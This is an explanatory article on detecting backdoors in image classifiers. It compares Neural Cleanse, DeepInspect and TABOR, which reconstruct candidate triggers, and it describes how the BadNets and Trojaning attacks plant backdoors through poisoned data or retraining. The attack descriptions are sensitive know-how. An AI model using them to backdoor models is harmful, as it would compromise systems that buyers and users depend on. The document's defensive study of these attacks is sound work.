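# Inspecting a neural network for backdoors by generating candidate triggers and scoring its labels

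## What is a backdoor in a neural network, and how can a finished model be inspected for one?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until the predictions match a large set of labelled examples. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model returns a label the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. Many papers call a backdoor a trojan.

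Training a network is expensive, so many users pay a third party to do it, or download a finished network and adapt it. This exposes them to backdoors, because nobody can tell from the weights what a network will do with every possible input. Some defences therefore examine the finished model. For each label, they generate a candidate trigger, a pattern that pushes inputs to that label whether or not anyone planted it, and then check whether one label's candidate is suspiciously small. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues) and *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) each propose a method of this kind and compare it with an earlier one, Neural Cleanse.

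### A stop sign with a yellow sticker

The usual example comes from *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to find traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They planted backdoors with three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, depending on which trigger was used. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

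Percentages like these are attack success rates: the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. For a test set $D$, a target label $t$ and a classifier $f$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in D : f(x') = t\}|}{|D|}$$

where $x'$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added. Papers differ on whether $D$ includes images that belong to the target label anyway. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, keep them in, which flatters a weak trigger: on a balanced task with ten labels, a trigger that did nothing at all would still score about 10%. For a working backdoor the choice hardly matters, since most attacks aim above 95%.

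Most work on inspection assumes a broader kind of backdoor than the one in the stop-sign experiment, where Gu and colleagues relabelled only stop signs. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues define a backdoor as a pattern that sends inputs of any true label to one target label, which they call infected. Their definition also separates backdoors from adversarial examples, which are small changes, computed for one image, that fool an untampered network. However, a search for triggers can also find universal perturbations, single patterns that mislead an untampered network on many different images. Gu and colleagues note that other researchers had already found such patterns.

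### Two ways to plant a backdoor

In the BadNets attack, the attacker controls the training and poisons the data by stamping a chosen trigger on a random subset of the training images and changing their labels to a chosen target. The attacker then trains the network on the mixture of clean and poisoned images. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing one network that does the intended task, another that detects the trigger, and a final layer that substitutes the attacker's answer when the trigger is detected. Because the attacker must keep the architecture the customer specified, training has to fit all of this into the weights of a single ordinary network. In some of their traffic-sign models, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded even when only 10% of the training images were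 poisoned.

The Trojaning attack starts from somebody else's finished model and needs none of its training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, proceed in three phases:

- They choose a region of the image, for instance the outline of a logo, and adjust the pixel values inside it until they strongly excite a few selected neurons in the network. Those pixels become the trigger.
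- They reconstruct substitute training images, one label at a time, by altering an averaged picture until the model assigns it to the label with high confidence. This is model inversion.
- They retrain the later layers on the substitute images, with and without the trigger, so that the excited neurons lead to the target label and everything else stays roughly as it was.

This attack takes minutes to hours, whereas training the original model may have taken weeks. Across five applications, it added an average of 2.35% to the error on the original test data. The researchers found that an arbitrary logo has only a small effect on most neurons, and that retraining the network to respond to one spoils its normal behaviour, so the attacker has to generate the trigger from the model itself.

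NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies BadNets as backdoor poisoning and the Trojaning attack as model poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The distinction matters to a buyer because a clean training set doesn't rule out a backdoor, which an attacker can add after the original training.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

People usually check a model trained by someone else by measuring its accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples that the trainer has not seen. These examples don't contain the trigger, so the check doesn't activate the backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested backdoors in a handwritten-digit classifier for all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network,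 and in some cases it was lower. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

The traffic-sign results are less tidy. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the honestly trained network, and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the networks with the square, bomb and flower triggers. The bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target label, was 76.3%, down from 88.3% in the honestly trained network. Someone who had both networks might well have noticed that drop. But a customer who outsourced the training has no honestly trained network to compare against, only a minimum accuracy that the delivered model must reach, and 87% may be enough.

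A tester who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor by adding the trigger to test images. But the trigger can have any shape, colour and position, so guessing it is impractical, and the tester does not know the target label either.

### Inspecting the model or filtering its inputs

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences into those that act during training, on the finished model, or at runtime. Defences during training look for poisoned examples or change the learning procedure, so a customer who receives only a finished network cannot use them. Runtime defences examine each input and try to reject those that contain a trigger.

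Chen and colleagues distinguish a "sanity check" of the input from one of the pre-trained model. An input filter has to work for as long as the model is in service, and it first faces a real trigger during an attack. In the traffic example, it must recognise the sticker while the car is approaching the junction. Popovic and colleagues argue that the developer of a safety-critical system must determine whether the model has a backdoor before deployment, rather than wait for a user to become the first victim. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, likewise intended its TrojAI programme to produce software that detects backdoors in AI models before they are deployed. At that stage, the inspector has no triggered input to study and must work out from the model alone what one would look like.

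### What the inspector has to work with

The ways an inspector can examine a model depend on their access to it. An inspector with white-box access can read the model's weights or compute gradients through it. A gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which a small change would shift the output. An inspector with probability access can only send inputs and see the probability of each label, as a customer of an online service might. With label-only access, each query returns just the predicted label.

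Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, consider query access the realistic case for commercial services, because vendors keep their models private as intellectual property. Their method, B3D, uses the model's output probabilities. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) uses only predicted labels and is intended for models inside devices and cloud services.

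Whether the inspector has clean data, meaning correctly labelled inputs without any trigger, is a separate matter. A hospital might hold the weights of a diagnostic model and none of the patient scans that went into it, while the customer of an image-recognition service may have plenty of suitable photographs and no sight of the weights. Both conditions vary across the methods:

| Access the method uses | With clean images | Without clean images |
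|---|---|---|
| Weights or gradients | Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues; TABOR, by Guo and colleagues | DeepInspect, by Chen and colleagues; a scan of the last layer's weights, by Yu and colleagues |
| Probabilities | B3D, by Dong and colleagues | B3D with synthetic images, by Dong and colleagues |
| Labels only | AEVA, by Guo and colleagues, with 40 images per label | |

The placement of DeepInspect and TABOR in the top row is debatable. Both papers describe an inspector who sees only the model's probabilities, but Dong and colleagues classify both methods as white-box because they search for triggers using gradients computed through the model.

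### Neural Cleanse, the white-box baseline

Wang and colleagues assume a defender who has the trained model, a set of clean labelled images and enough computing power to run an optimisation. They describe a trigger by two arrays. The mask $m$ gives each pixel position a number between 0 and 1, and the pattern $\Delta$ gives it a colour. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ produces a new image $x' = A(x, m, \Delta)$, whose value at row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $c$ is

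$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

The pattern replaces the pixel where the mask is 1, the pixel stays unchanged where the mask is 0, and values in between blend the two. Earlier attacks used only 0 and 1, but Wang and colleagues allow values in between so that an optimiser can use the gradient to change the mask in small steps.

To examine a label $y_t$, they look for the mask and pattern that minimise a sum of two terms over the set $X$ of clean images:

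$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\, \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The classification loss $\ell$ (cross-entropy) is small when the model assigns the stamped images to $y_t$ with high probability. The L1 norm $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, which for an all-or-nothing mask is the number of pixels it covers. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search penalizes each pixel. Setting it too high produces a tiny patch that changes the label of few images, while setting it too low can let the patch spread over much of the picture. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the model classifies more than 99% of the clean images as $y_t$ once they are stamped. The search changes only the mask and the pattern, not the model's weights.

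Why should the result betray a backdoor? Write $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ for the smallest change that sends every input to label $i$, and $|T_t|$ for the size of the attacker's trigger for the target label $t$. The premise of the method is

$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \ne t}\, \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

The left-hand inequality is nearly true by definition. The attacker's trigger is itself a change that sends inputs to $t$, so the smallest such change cannot be larger. The right-hand inequality is an empirical assumption. It holds if the attacker kept the trigger small to avoid notice, and if a model without a backdoor would need a large change to every image before it classified them all as, say, yield signs. An attacker can work against this assumption, for example by making the backdoor respond only to inputs from certain classes, as in the stop-sign experiment.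 Wang and colleagues treat this case separately.

Since the defender does not know the target label, the search runs once for every label, and a model with 43 labels yields 43 candidate triggers. Guo and colleagues point out in TABOR that the optimisation always settles on some solution for any label, even in a clean model, so finding a candidate is not evidence of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse instead compares candidates across labels. It ranks them by the L1 norm of their masks and applies an outlier test, based on the median absolute deviation, to find any that are abnormally small. This test only makes sense if most labels are uninfected, which Wang and colleagues assume, reasoning that an attacker who plants many backdoors in one model risks discovery.

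They tested the method on four models with BadNets backdoors, one that classified digits, one that classified traffic signs and two that recognized faces. They also tested it on two face-recognition models that the inventors of the Trojaning attack had infected. The method flagged all six and none of their clean counterparts. In each infected model, as the method assumes, the mask for the infected label was much smaller than the smallest mask for any other label. The test was narrow, though, because it covered only six infected models, all with small or moderate patches.

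A candidate trigger can activate a backdoor without being a copy of the attacker's trigger. In the traffic-sign model, the attacker's trigger was a white square of 16 pixels in the bottom right corner, and the search returned a patch in the same place with a norm of 14.71. In one of the Trojaning models, the attacker's square covered about 3,481 pixels, while the candidate had a norm of 311 and was in a different part of the image. It still activated the same neurons as the attacker's trigger.

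Chen and colleagues object that the method requires clean images, white-box access, and a separate search for every label, which becomes slow for models with thousands of labels. They designed DeepInspect to work without any of these.

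## How does DeepInspect generate candidate triggers without training data?

Chen and colleagues assume an inspector who knows the dimensions of the model's inputs, the number of labels, and the probability the model gives to each label for any input. The inspector has no clean images and no honestly trained model to compare with. DeepInspect therefore reconstructs substitute images from the model itself. It then trains a second network, the generator, to produce candidate triggers that work on the substitutes, and checks whether the candidate for one label is abnormally small.

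DeepInspect relies on the same premise as Neural Cleanse, but Chen and colleagues explain it geometrically. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. An attacker who poisons the training data adds points that lie close to ordinary images but carry the target label. Training on these points brings the target label's region within a small change of ordinary images of every other label.

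### Substitute images from model inversion

The inspector needs images on which to try out a candidate trigger. DeepInspect obtains them by model inversion, which the Trojaning attack also uses to replace missing training data. It takes its version from Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, who wanted to show that a face-recognition service could leak pictures of the people it had been trained on. For a chosen label $t$, the method looks for an image $x$ that minimises the cost

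$$c(x) = 1 - f(x; t) + \text{AuxInfo}(x)$$

where $f(x; t)$ is the probability that the model gives to $t$ when it receives $x$. Suppose the model gives a blank image a 2% probability of being a stop sign. The first part of the cost is then 0.98. Gradient descent changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats this until the probability is high. The last term is optional and brings in anything else the inspector knows about the image. Fredrikson and colleagues set it to zero when they had only a person's name, and they used a blurred photograph as extra information in a separate attack.

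They tested the method on three networks that recognised 40 people. Each reconstruction started from an all-zero image and ran for up to 5,000 steps. They then asked crowd workers to match each reconstruction to one of five photographs. For the simplest network, which had no hidden layers, workers picked the right person up to 87% of the time when that person was among the five. The reconstructions from a network with one hidden layer showed only a faint outline of the face, and those from a network with two hidden layers were even blurrier.

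DeepInspect inspects much deeper networks than these, so its substitute images may be unrecognisable to a person. They don't have to be recognisable, as long as the model confidently assigns them to known labels, because the generator's task is to change those labels. In their timing experiments, Chen and colleagues reconstruct five images per label, or 50 images for a digit classifier and 13,110 for a face-recognition model with 2,622 labels.

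The quality of the substitute images could still affect the result. Gradient descent on raw pixels can reach a high probability through patterns that no camera would produce. If a small change is enough to move such an image to another label, the candidate triggers for clean labels will also be small, and an infected label will stand out less. In a backdoored model, inverting the target label might also reproduce part of the trigger, because an image that contains the trigger has a high probability for that label.

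Later work on model inversion produces much better images. *The Secret Revealer* describes a method that uses public images, which can be very generic, to learn what plausible pictures look like, and then searches among such pictures. On a face-recognition model, this method improved on earlier work by about 75% in how accurately the reconstructions identified people. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain that this kind of search does better because it filters out the parts of the gradient that lead away from realistic images and keeps the parts that carry information about the label. An inspector could replace DeepInspect's first step with such a method, but would need some public images of roughly the right kind.

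*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) presents a detector that can skip the reconstruction and start from an image of pure noise. It searches for a mask and a perturbation that activate the network's neurons as strongly as possible, since backdoored networks tend to show unusually high activation in certain neurons. This search requires access to the network's internal activations, which Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid needing.

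### A generator trained against a fixed model

DeepInspect produces its candidates with a variant of the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as a way to produce artificial data such as images. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image comes from a collection of real ones rather than from the generator. Training alternates between the two networks, one of which maximises the quantity that the other minimises:

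$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

As the discriminator gets better at telling artificial images from real ones, the generator has to make its images more convincing. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator eventually reproduces the distribution of the real images if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step.

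In the basic version, the user cannot choose what the generator draws. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) solved this by feeding a label to both networks as an additional input. After training on handwritten digits, one generator could draw any requested digit, and each sample of noise produced a different version of it.

DeepInspect keeps the conditional generator, written $G(z, t)$, but the generator now outputs a trigger instead of a complete picture. DeepInspect adds this trigger to a substitute image $x$ to get $x + G(z, t)$. The inspected model replaces the discriminator. Its weights stay fixed, so training changes only the generator, whereas an ordinary GAN trains the discriminator from scratch alongside the generator.

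The largest difference from an ordinary GAN is that the inspector has no real examples. A GAN that draws faces learns from photographs of faces, but nobody can give the inspector a collection of the attacker's triggers. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, argue that ordinary GANs are unsuitable for this problem because they need samples from the distribution they imitate. The inspector can only propose a trigger, run it through the model and measure how well it works. DeepInspect does essentially this, using gradients computed through the model to improve the generator.

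The proof by Goodfellow and colleagues therefore does not carry over. They also warn that a generator can collapse, turning many different noise samples into the same output, if it trains for too long while the discriminator stays the same. In DeepInspect the discriminator always stays the same, and none of the losses rewards variety. Chen and colleagues describe their generator as learning a probability distribution over triggers, and treat an attacker's fixed pattern as the special case in which this distribution is constant. A collapsed generator may be good enough for detection, because the inspector needs only one small working trigger per label. Variety matters more for patching, which uses the generated triggers to retrain the model.

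Qiao and colleagues found evidence of a distribution of triggers to learn, even when the attacker used only one. They planted a single 3×3 trigger in a model that classifies small photographs, then repeatedly searched over pixel values from different random starting points. The searches found a continuous range of triggers, many of which had a higher attack success rate than the original. To cover this range, they train their generators with an extra term that rewards varied output, measured by its entropy.

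### The three losses

The generator starts out producing meaningless patterns, and its training has to make them effective and keep them small. Chen and colleagues combine three losses for this purpose. The trigger loss measures whether the model assigns the altered image to the label under examination:

$$L_{\text{trigger}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log f(x + G(z,t);\, t)\big]$$

The loss is about 4.6 when the model gives $t$ a probability of 1%, and about 0.05 when the probability is 95%. The generator receives the noise and the label but not the image, so it cannot adapt a trigger to each image. A trigger has a low average loss only if it works across the substitute images.

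This distinguishes DeepInspect from AdvGAN, a very similar method for attacking clean models that Xiao, Li and colleagues had published a year earlier in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018). AdvGAN also trains a generator with three losses, for reaching a target label, looking realistic and keeping the perturbation small. But its generator takes an image as input and computes a separate perturbation for each image. Such perturbations can be tiny in any model, so they would be useless for finding a backdoor.

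The adversarial loss comes from ordinary GAN training:

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(D_{\text{prob}}(x + G(z,t)) - 1)^2\big]$$

Its stated purpose is to make the altered image indistinguishable from the original. In an ordinary GAN, $D_{\text{prob}}$ would be the probability that the image is real, and the loss would be zero when the discriminator gives the altered image a probability of 1. But a traffic sign classifier only gives probabilities for labels such as stop signs and speed limits, not for whether an image is real. Chen and colleagues do not explain which of the model's outputs they use here. If they use the probability of label $t$, this loss raises the same probability as the trigger loss and adds little.

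AdvGAN avoids the difficulty by training a separate discriminator on real images. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, removing the adversarial term, which uses this discriminator, lowered the attack success rate from 98.3% to 91.1%. An inspector without real images cannot train such a discriminator, so this result is weak evidence of how much the corresponding term helps DeepInspect.

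The perturbation loss limits the size of the trigger:

$$L_{\text{pert}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\; \lVert G(z,t) \rVert_1 - \tau)\big]$$

The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of all the changes the trigger makes, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the inspector chooses. The loss is a hinge function, which is zero up to the threshold and increases linearly above it. For example, on a black background with pixel values between 0 and 1, a white 4×4 square has a norm of 16, so the loss is 6 with a threshold of 10 and zero with a threshold of 20.

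Neural Cleanse penalises the sum of the mask, however small the mask already is. DeepInspect has no mask and instead penalises the sum of the changes in pixel values, but only above the threshold $\tau$. Below it, the penalty does not push the generator to shrink a trigger any further. Chen and colleagues use this hinge loss itself as the score of a label, so all triggers below $\tau$ score zero and the choice of $\tau$ affects the comparison between labels.

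The generator minimises the weighted sum

$$L = L_{\text{trigger}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{GAN}} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{pert}}$$

Chen and colleagues choose the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ so that the generated triggers reach an attack success rate of at least 95%. Without a minimum success rate, the trigger sizes couldn't be meaningfully compared, because a trigger can always be made smaller by letting it fail more often. Neural Cleanse uses a similar rule with a 99% threshold, but adjusts its weight during the search for each label. DeepInspect uses one pair of weights for a generator that covers all the labels.

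Even with this rule, the generator also finds triggers for clean models, as Neural Cleanse does, because the losses don't favour patterns an attacker might have planted over other patterns that work. A more recent method, *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025), addresses this by restricting the search to realistic images. It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned from a large collection of pictures to turn noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, *DISTIL* uses the inspected model's gradients to steer the image towards a target label and away from a source label. It also adds random noise along the way, so that the process does not settle on a fragile pattern that would fool any network.

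To measure how much the diffusion model contributed to DISTIL, Mirzaei and colleagues replaced it with a direct pixel search that used clean images. They compared how accurately the two versions distinguished infected from clean models from IARPA's TrojAI programme. The pixel search was 74.5% accurate on the earliest set of models and 57.4% accurate on the latest. The diffusion version, which generated its triggers without clean images, was 83.1% and 80.4% accurate on the same sets. In this comparison, the diffusion model's learned knowledge of images helped more than access to clean examples. DISTIL still needs some data because it scores its triggers on held-out clean images, whereas DeepInspect uses only its generator's output for scoring.

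### One generator for all labels

Neural Cleanse solves a new optimisation problem for each label, whereas DeepInspect trains one generator that takes the label as an input. Each round of training uses a randomly chosen label as the target, so the same weights learn to produce triggers for every label. After training, the inspector feeds in each label in turn and records the size of the resulting trigger. Using one generator is meant to save time on models with thousands of labels. However, *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with DeepInspect, names DeepInspect's running time on large models as a drawback.

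Large images cause a separate problem because the generator must produce one number for each value in the image. A handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 28×28 pixels, or 784 values, while a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels has 150,528. Chen and colleagues found that a generator with enough layers for such photographs required too much computation to train, and that its training was unstable.

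DeepInspect solves this with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a much shorter code and then reconstructs the image from it. DeepInspect trains the auto-encoder on the substitute images, then places its decoder, the half that does the reconstruction, between the generator and the inspected model. The generator then only has to produce a short code, which the decoder expands to a full-sized trigger.

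The decoder also restricts what the generator can produce. It was trained only to reproduce images from model inversion, so a sharp-edged square or a watermark may be hard to represent in its latent code. Chen and colleagues nevertheless detected both kinds of trigger in large images, so the candidates were evidently close enough to activate the backdoors.

### Tests on five infected models

Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in five models with the two attacks described earlier. The smallest distinguishes the ten digits of MNIST, and another classifies the 43 kinds of German traffic signs in GTSRB. ResNet-18 is a general image classifier with 1,000 labels, and VGGFace recognises 2,622 people.

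| Infected model | Labels | Attack | Trigger | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | BadNets | white square, 4×4 pixels | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB | 43 | BadNets | white square, 4×4 pixels | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | Trojaning | 40×40 pixels | 85.9% (correct label among the top five) | 98.3% |
| VGGFace | 2,622 | Trojaning | square, about 3,512 pixels | 70.8% | 99.9% |
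| VGGFace | 2,622 | Trojaning | watermark, about 3,512 pixels | 71.4% | 97.4% |

They used the auto-encoder for the last three. DeepInspect judged each model by how far its smallest trigger lay below the median, and it flagged all five infected models and none of the clean models used for comparison. The trigger for the infected label was substantially smaller than those for the other labels, as the method assumes. The trigger sizes for the clean labels also varied less than with Neural Cleanse, which makes an outlier easier to recognise.

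DeepInspect made no errors in these tests, but they included only five infected models. A detector that missed 45% of backdoors would still catch all five about one time in twenty. Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and reported the averages. Repetition evens out the randomness in training the generator, but it adds no new models, and an average above the cutoff doesn't mean that every run was above it. By 2022, the standard of evidence had changed. Zhang and colleagues tested their own detector on 288 held-out TrojAI models, half of them infected, from a collection that covers 23 architectures. They did not report results for DeepInspect on these models.

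Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the trigger, since both methods rely on the infected label needing a smaller change than the others. They planted white squares of different sizes in GTSRB models, whose images are 32×32 pixels, and ran DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse on each. DeepInspect detected every backdoor, while Neural Cleanse missed the 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 squares, and its evidence for a backdoor tended to weaken as the trigger grew. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern for MNIST but don't show the figures.

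A 16×16 square covers a quarter of the image, and a change that large may be enough to reach a clean label too, which would explain the failures with large squares. The failure at 2×2 is more surprising, because a four-pixel trigger should make the infected label stand out most. The search probably never found those four pixels.

The images may partly explain Neural Cleanse's misses. Chen and colleagues ran it on the same reconstructed images that DeepInspect uses, not on clean ones. That is a fair comparison for an inspector who has no data, but Wang and colleagues did not design Neural Cleanse for those conditions, and it might have caught the same backdoors with real photographs of traffic signs. When Chen and colleagues compared the methods with clean images available, DeepInspect detected backdoors only about as well as Neural Cleanse.

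## How does TABOR search for triggers and reject false ones?

TABOR addresses a weakness in Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect, which return a candidate trigger for every label, even in a clean model. This happens because the network's loss has many local minima, points where no small change to the trigger brings an improvement. A high success rate doesn't help distinguish real triggers from false ones. In *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), Neural Cleanse's candidates worked on more than 99% of images in both clean and backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

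Neural Cleanse deals with false candidates only after the search, by comparing their sizes. Guo and colleagues try to prevent most of them by adding penalties to the search objective for features that false candidates tend to have and planted triggers tend to lack. They then compare the labels using a new score instead of the mask's L1 norm.

### Three kinds of unwanted solution

To find out what false candidates look like, Guo and colleagues trained one clean and one infected traffic-sign classifier and searched both for triggers. They call a candidate from a clean model a false alarm. An incorrect trigger comes from an infected model, but either belongs to an uninfected label or hardly overlaps with the attacker's trigger. They describe three faults in the candidates:

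- Some patterns are scattered across the image or far too large. The large ones usually don't overlap with the attacker's trigger.
- Some are compact and of a plausible size, but cover the part of the traffic sign that identifies it.
- Some cover the attacker's trigger and extend well beyond it. These correctly reveal the backdoor, but are poor copies of the trigger.

Two models are a small sample to generalise from. Also, Guo and colleagues' formula for this first search has no penalty on the mask's size, unlike the one in Neural Cleanse. This could explain some of the oversized patterns.

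### A penalty for each fault

TABOR uses the same mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ as Neural Cleanse. For a label $y_t$, it minimises the classification loss on the stamped images plus four penalties:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4$$

The first penalty is for size:

$$R_1 = \lambda_1 E(m) + \lambda_2 E(\Delta'), \qquad \Delta' = (1-m) \odot \Delta$$

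Here $\odot$ multiplies two arrays pixel by pixel, and $E$ is the elastic net, the sum of an array's L1 and L2 norms. Penalising $E(m)$ keeps the mask small, much as in Neural Cleanse. The array $\Delta'$ contains the part of the pattern's colour that the mask hides. For example, a pixel with colour 1 has the value 0.8 in $\Delta'$ if its mask value is 0.2, and 0 if its mask value is 1. Penalising $E(\Delta')$, the second half of the penalty, discourages faint patterns spread over a large area, whose masks can have a small L1 norm despite covering many pixels.

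The second penalty is for scatter. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_2 = \lambda_3\, s(m) + \lambda_4\, s(\Delta')$$

$$s(m) = \sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j} - m_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j} - m_{i+1,j})^2$$

For an all-or-nothing mask, $s(m)$ counts the places where a covered pixel borders an uncovered one. A 4×4 square in the middle of the image scores 16, and the same square in a corner scores 8 because two of its sides lie on the edge of the image. Sixteen isolated pixels score 64. The L1 norm is 16 in all three cases, so Neural Cleanse's size penalty is the same for each.

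The third penalty is for blocking the object. If a trigger sits beside the object, the model should still recognise the image after the inspector cuts out the region under the mask. TABOR measures this with the loss for the image's true label $y_x$:

$$R_3 = \lambda_5\, \ell\big(y_x,\, f(x \odot (1-m))\big)$$

When the mask covers the digits on a speed-limit sign, cropping removes them too, so the model can no longer identify the speed limit and the loss rises. Cropping sets pixels to zero. If zero meant black, cropping a black square would leave it unchanged, so the penalty makes sense for a black trigger only if zero represents another colour, as it does when pixel values are centred on their average.

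The fourth penalty is meant to trim patterns that extend beyond the true trigger. Guo and colleagues derive it from methods for explaining a classifier's predictions, which look for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the prediction. In a stamped image, those pixels should be the trigger. An inspector could stamp a candidate on many images, find the important pixels in each one, and keep those that most images have in common. To save computation, TABOR instead requires the trigger alone, with the rest of the image blank, to produce the target label:

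$$R_4 = \lambda_6\, \ell\big(y_t,\, f(m \odot \Delta)\big)$$

This rules out candidates that work only in combination with the image behind them. An oversized pattern that contains the true trigger can still pass the test, so the size penalty in $R_1$ has to remove the surplus pixels.

### Setting the six weights

The penalties have six weights, whereas Neural Cleanse has one. TABOR also adjusts its weights automatically during the search:

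1. The weights start at small values, so that the search first looks for any pattern that works.
2. After a round of optimisation, the inspector stamps the resulting trigger on clean images and measures how many the model assigns to the target label.
3. If the share reaches a chosen threshold, TABOR multiplies every weight by a fixed factor. Otherwise it divides them by that factor.
4. The process repeats until each penalty has almost stopped changing.

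All six weights rise and fall together, so their ratios stay at the values the inspector chose. For the traffic-sign models, Guo and colleagues started $\lambda_6$ at 0.01 and the other weights at 0.00001 or less. To test how much these starting values matter, they gave each weight two values a hundredfold apart and tried all 64 combinations. The results hardly changed, but they tested only one model, and its trigger, an 8×8 white square in the bottom right corner, was the one TABOR reconstructed best in their main tests.

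### Triggers in a corner

The inspector needs clean test images that resemble the training data, and their correct labels, which the third penalty uses. Guo and colleagues also assume that the trigger is a geometric shape or a common symbol in a corner of the image. They argue that a trigger in the middle would probably cover something important, and someone looking at the image might notice it. They exclude irregular triggers such as watermarks because, they say, real attackers usually prefer simple patterns that work reliably.

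None of TABOR's penalties requires a trigger to be in a corner, although *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) also describes TABOR as a search for shapes and symbols in corners. The second penalty is just lower for a square at the edge of the image, and the third only requires the object to remain recognisable. A small sticker at the bottom of a stop sign could satisfy both. An attacker who knows about TABOR has more to gain from a large or irregular trigger, or one that covers part of the object.

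### Tests on traffic signs and ImageNet

Guo and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors in 20 traffic-sign models trained on GTSRB, with 32×32-pixel images, and 20 models trained on 50 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at 224×224 pixels. The triggers were squares (white for GTSRB, black for ImageNet) in the top left or bottom right corner, and Firefox logos in the top right or bottom left. Each came in five sizes, from 6×6 to 14×14 pixels on GTSRB and from 20×20 to 100×100 on ImageNet. The largest covered about a fifth of the image. Each dataset had one infected model for every combination of trigger shape, position and size, plus one clean model.

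To measure how faithfully a candidate reproduces the attacker's trigger, they compare its mask $m$ with the attacker's mask $m^*$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\lVert m \odot m^* \rVert_1}{\lVert m \rVert_1}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\lVert m \odot m^* \rVert_1}{\lVert m^* \rVert_1}$$

Precision is the share of the candidate that lies on the true trigger, and recall is the share of the true trigger that the candidate covers. The F1 score combines them as $2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, which is high only if both are high and does not depend on colour.

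TABOR did best at reconstructing the 8×8 square at the bottom right of GTSRB images. Its candidate covered 98% of the square and very little outside it, for an F1 score of 0.966, compared with 0.578 for Neural Cleanse. TABOR did worst on the 20×20 logo at the bottom left of ImageNet images. Its candidate covered about 1% of the logo, and only about 5% of the candidate lay on the logo, for an F1 score of 0.018, compared with 0.239 for Neural Cleanse.

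The averages show that the shape of the trigger mattered a great deal:

| Triggers (ten models each) | Mean F1, Neural Cleanse | Mean F1, TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, white squares | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GTSRB, Firefox logos | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, black squares | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, Firefox logos | 0.09 | 0.21 |

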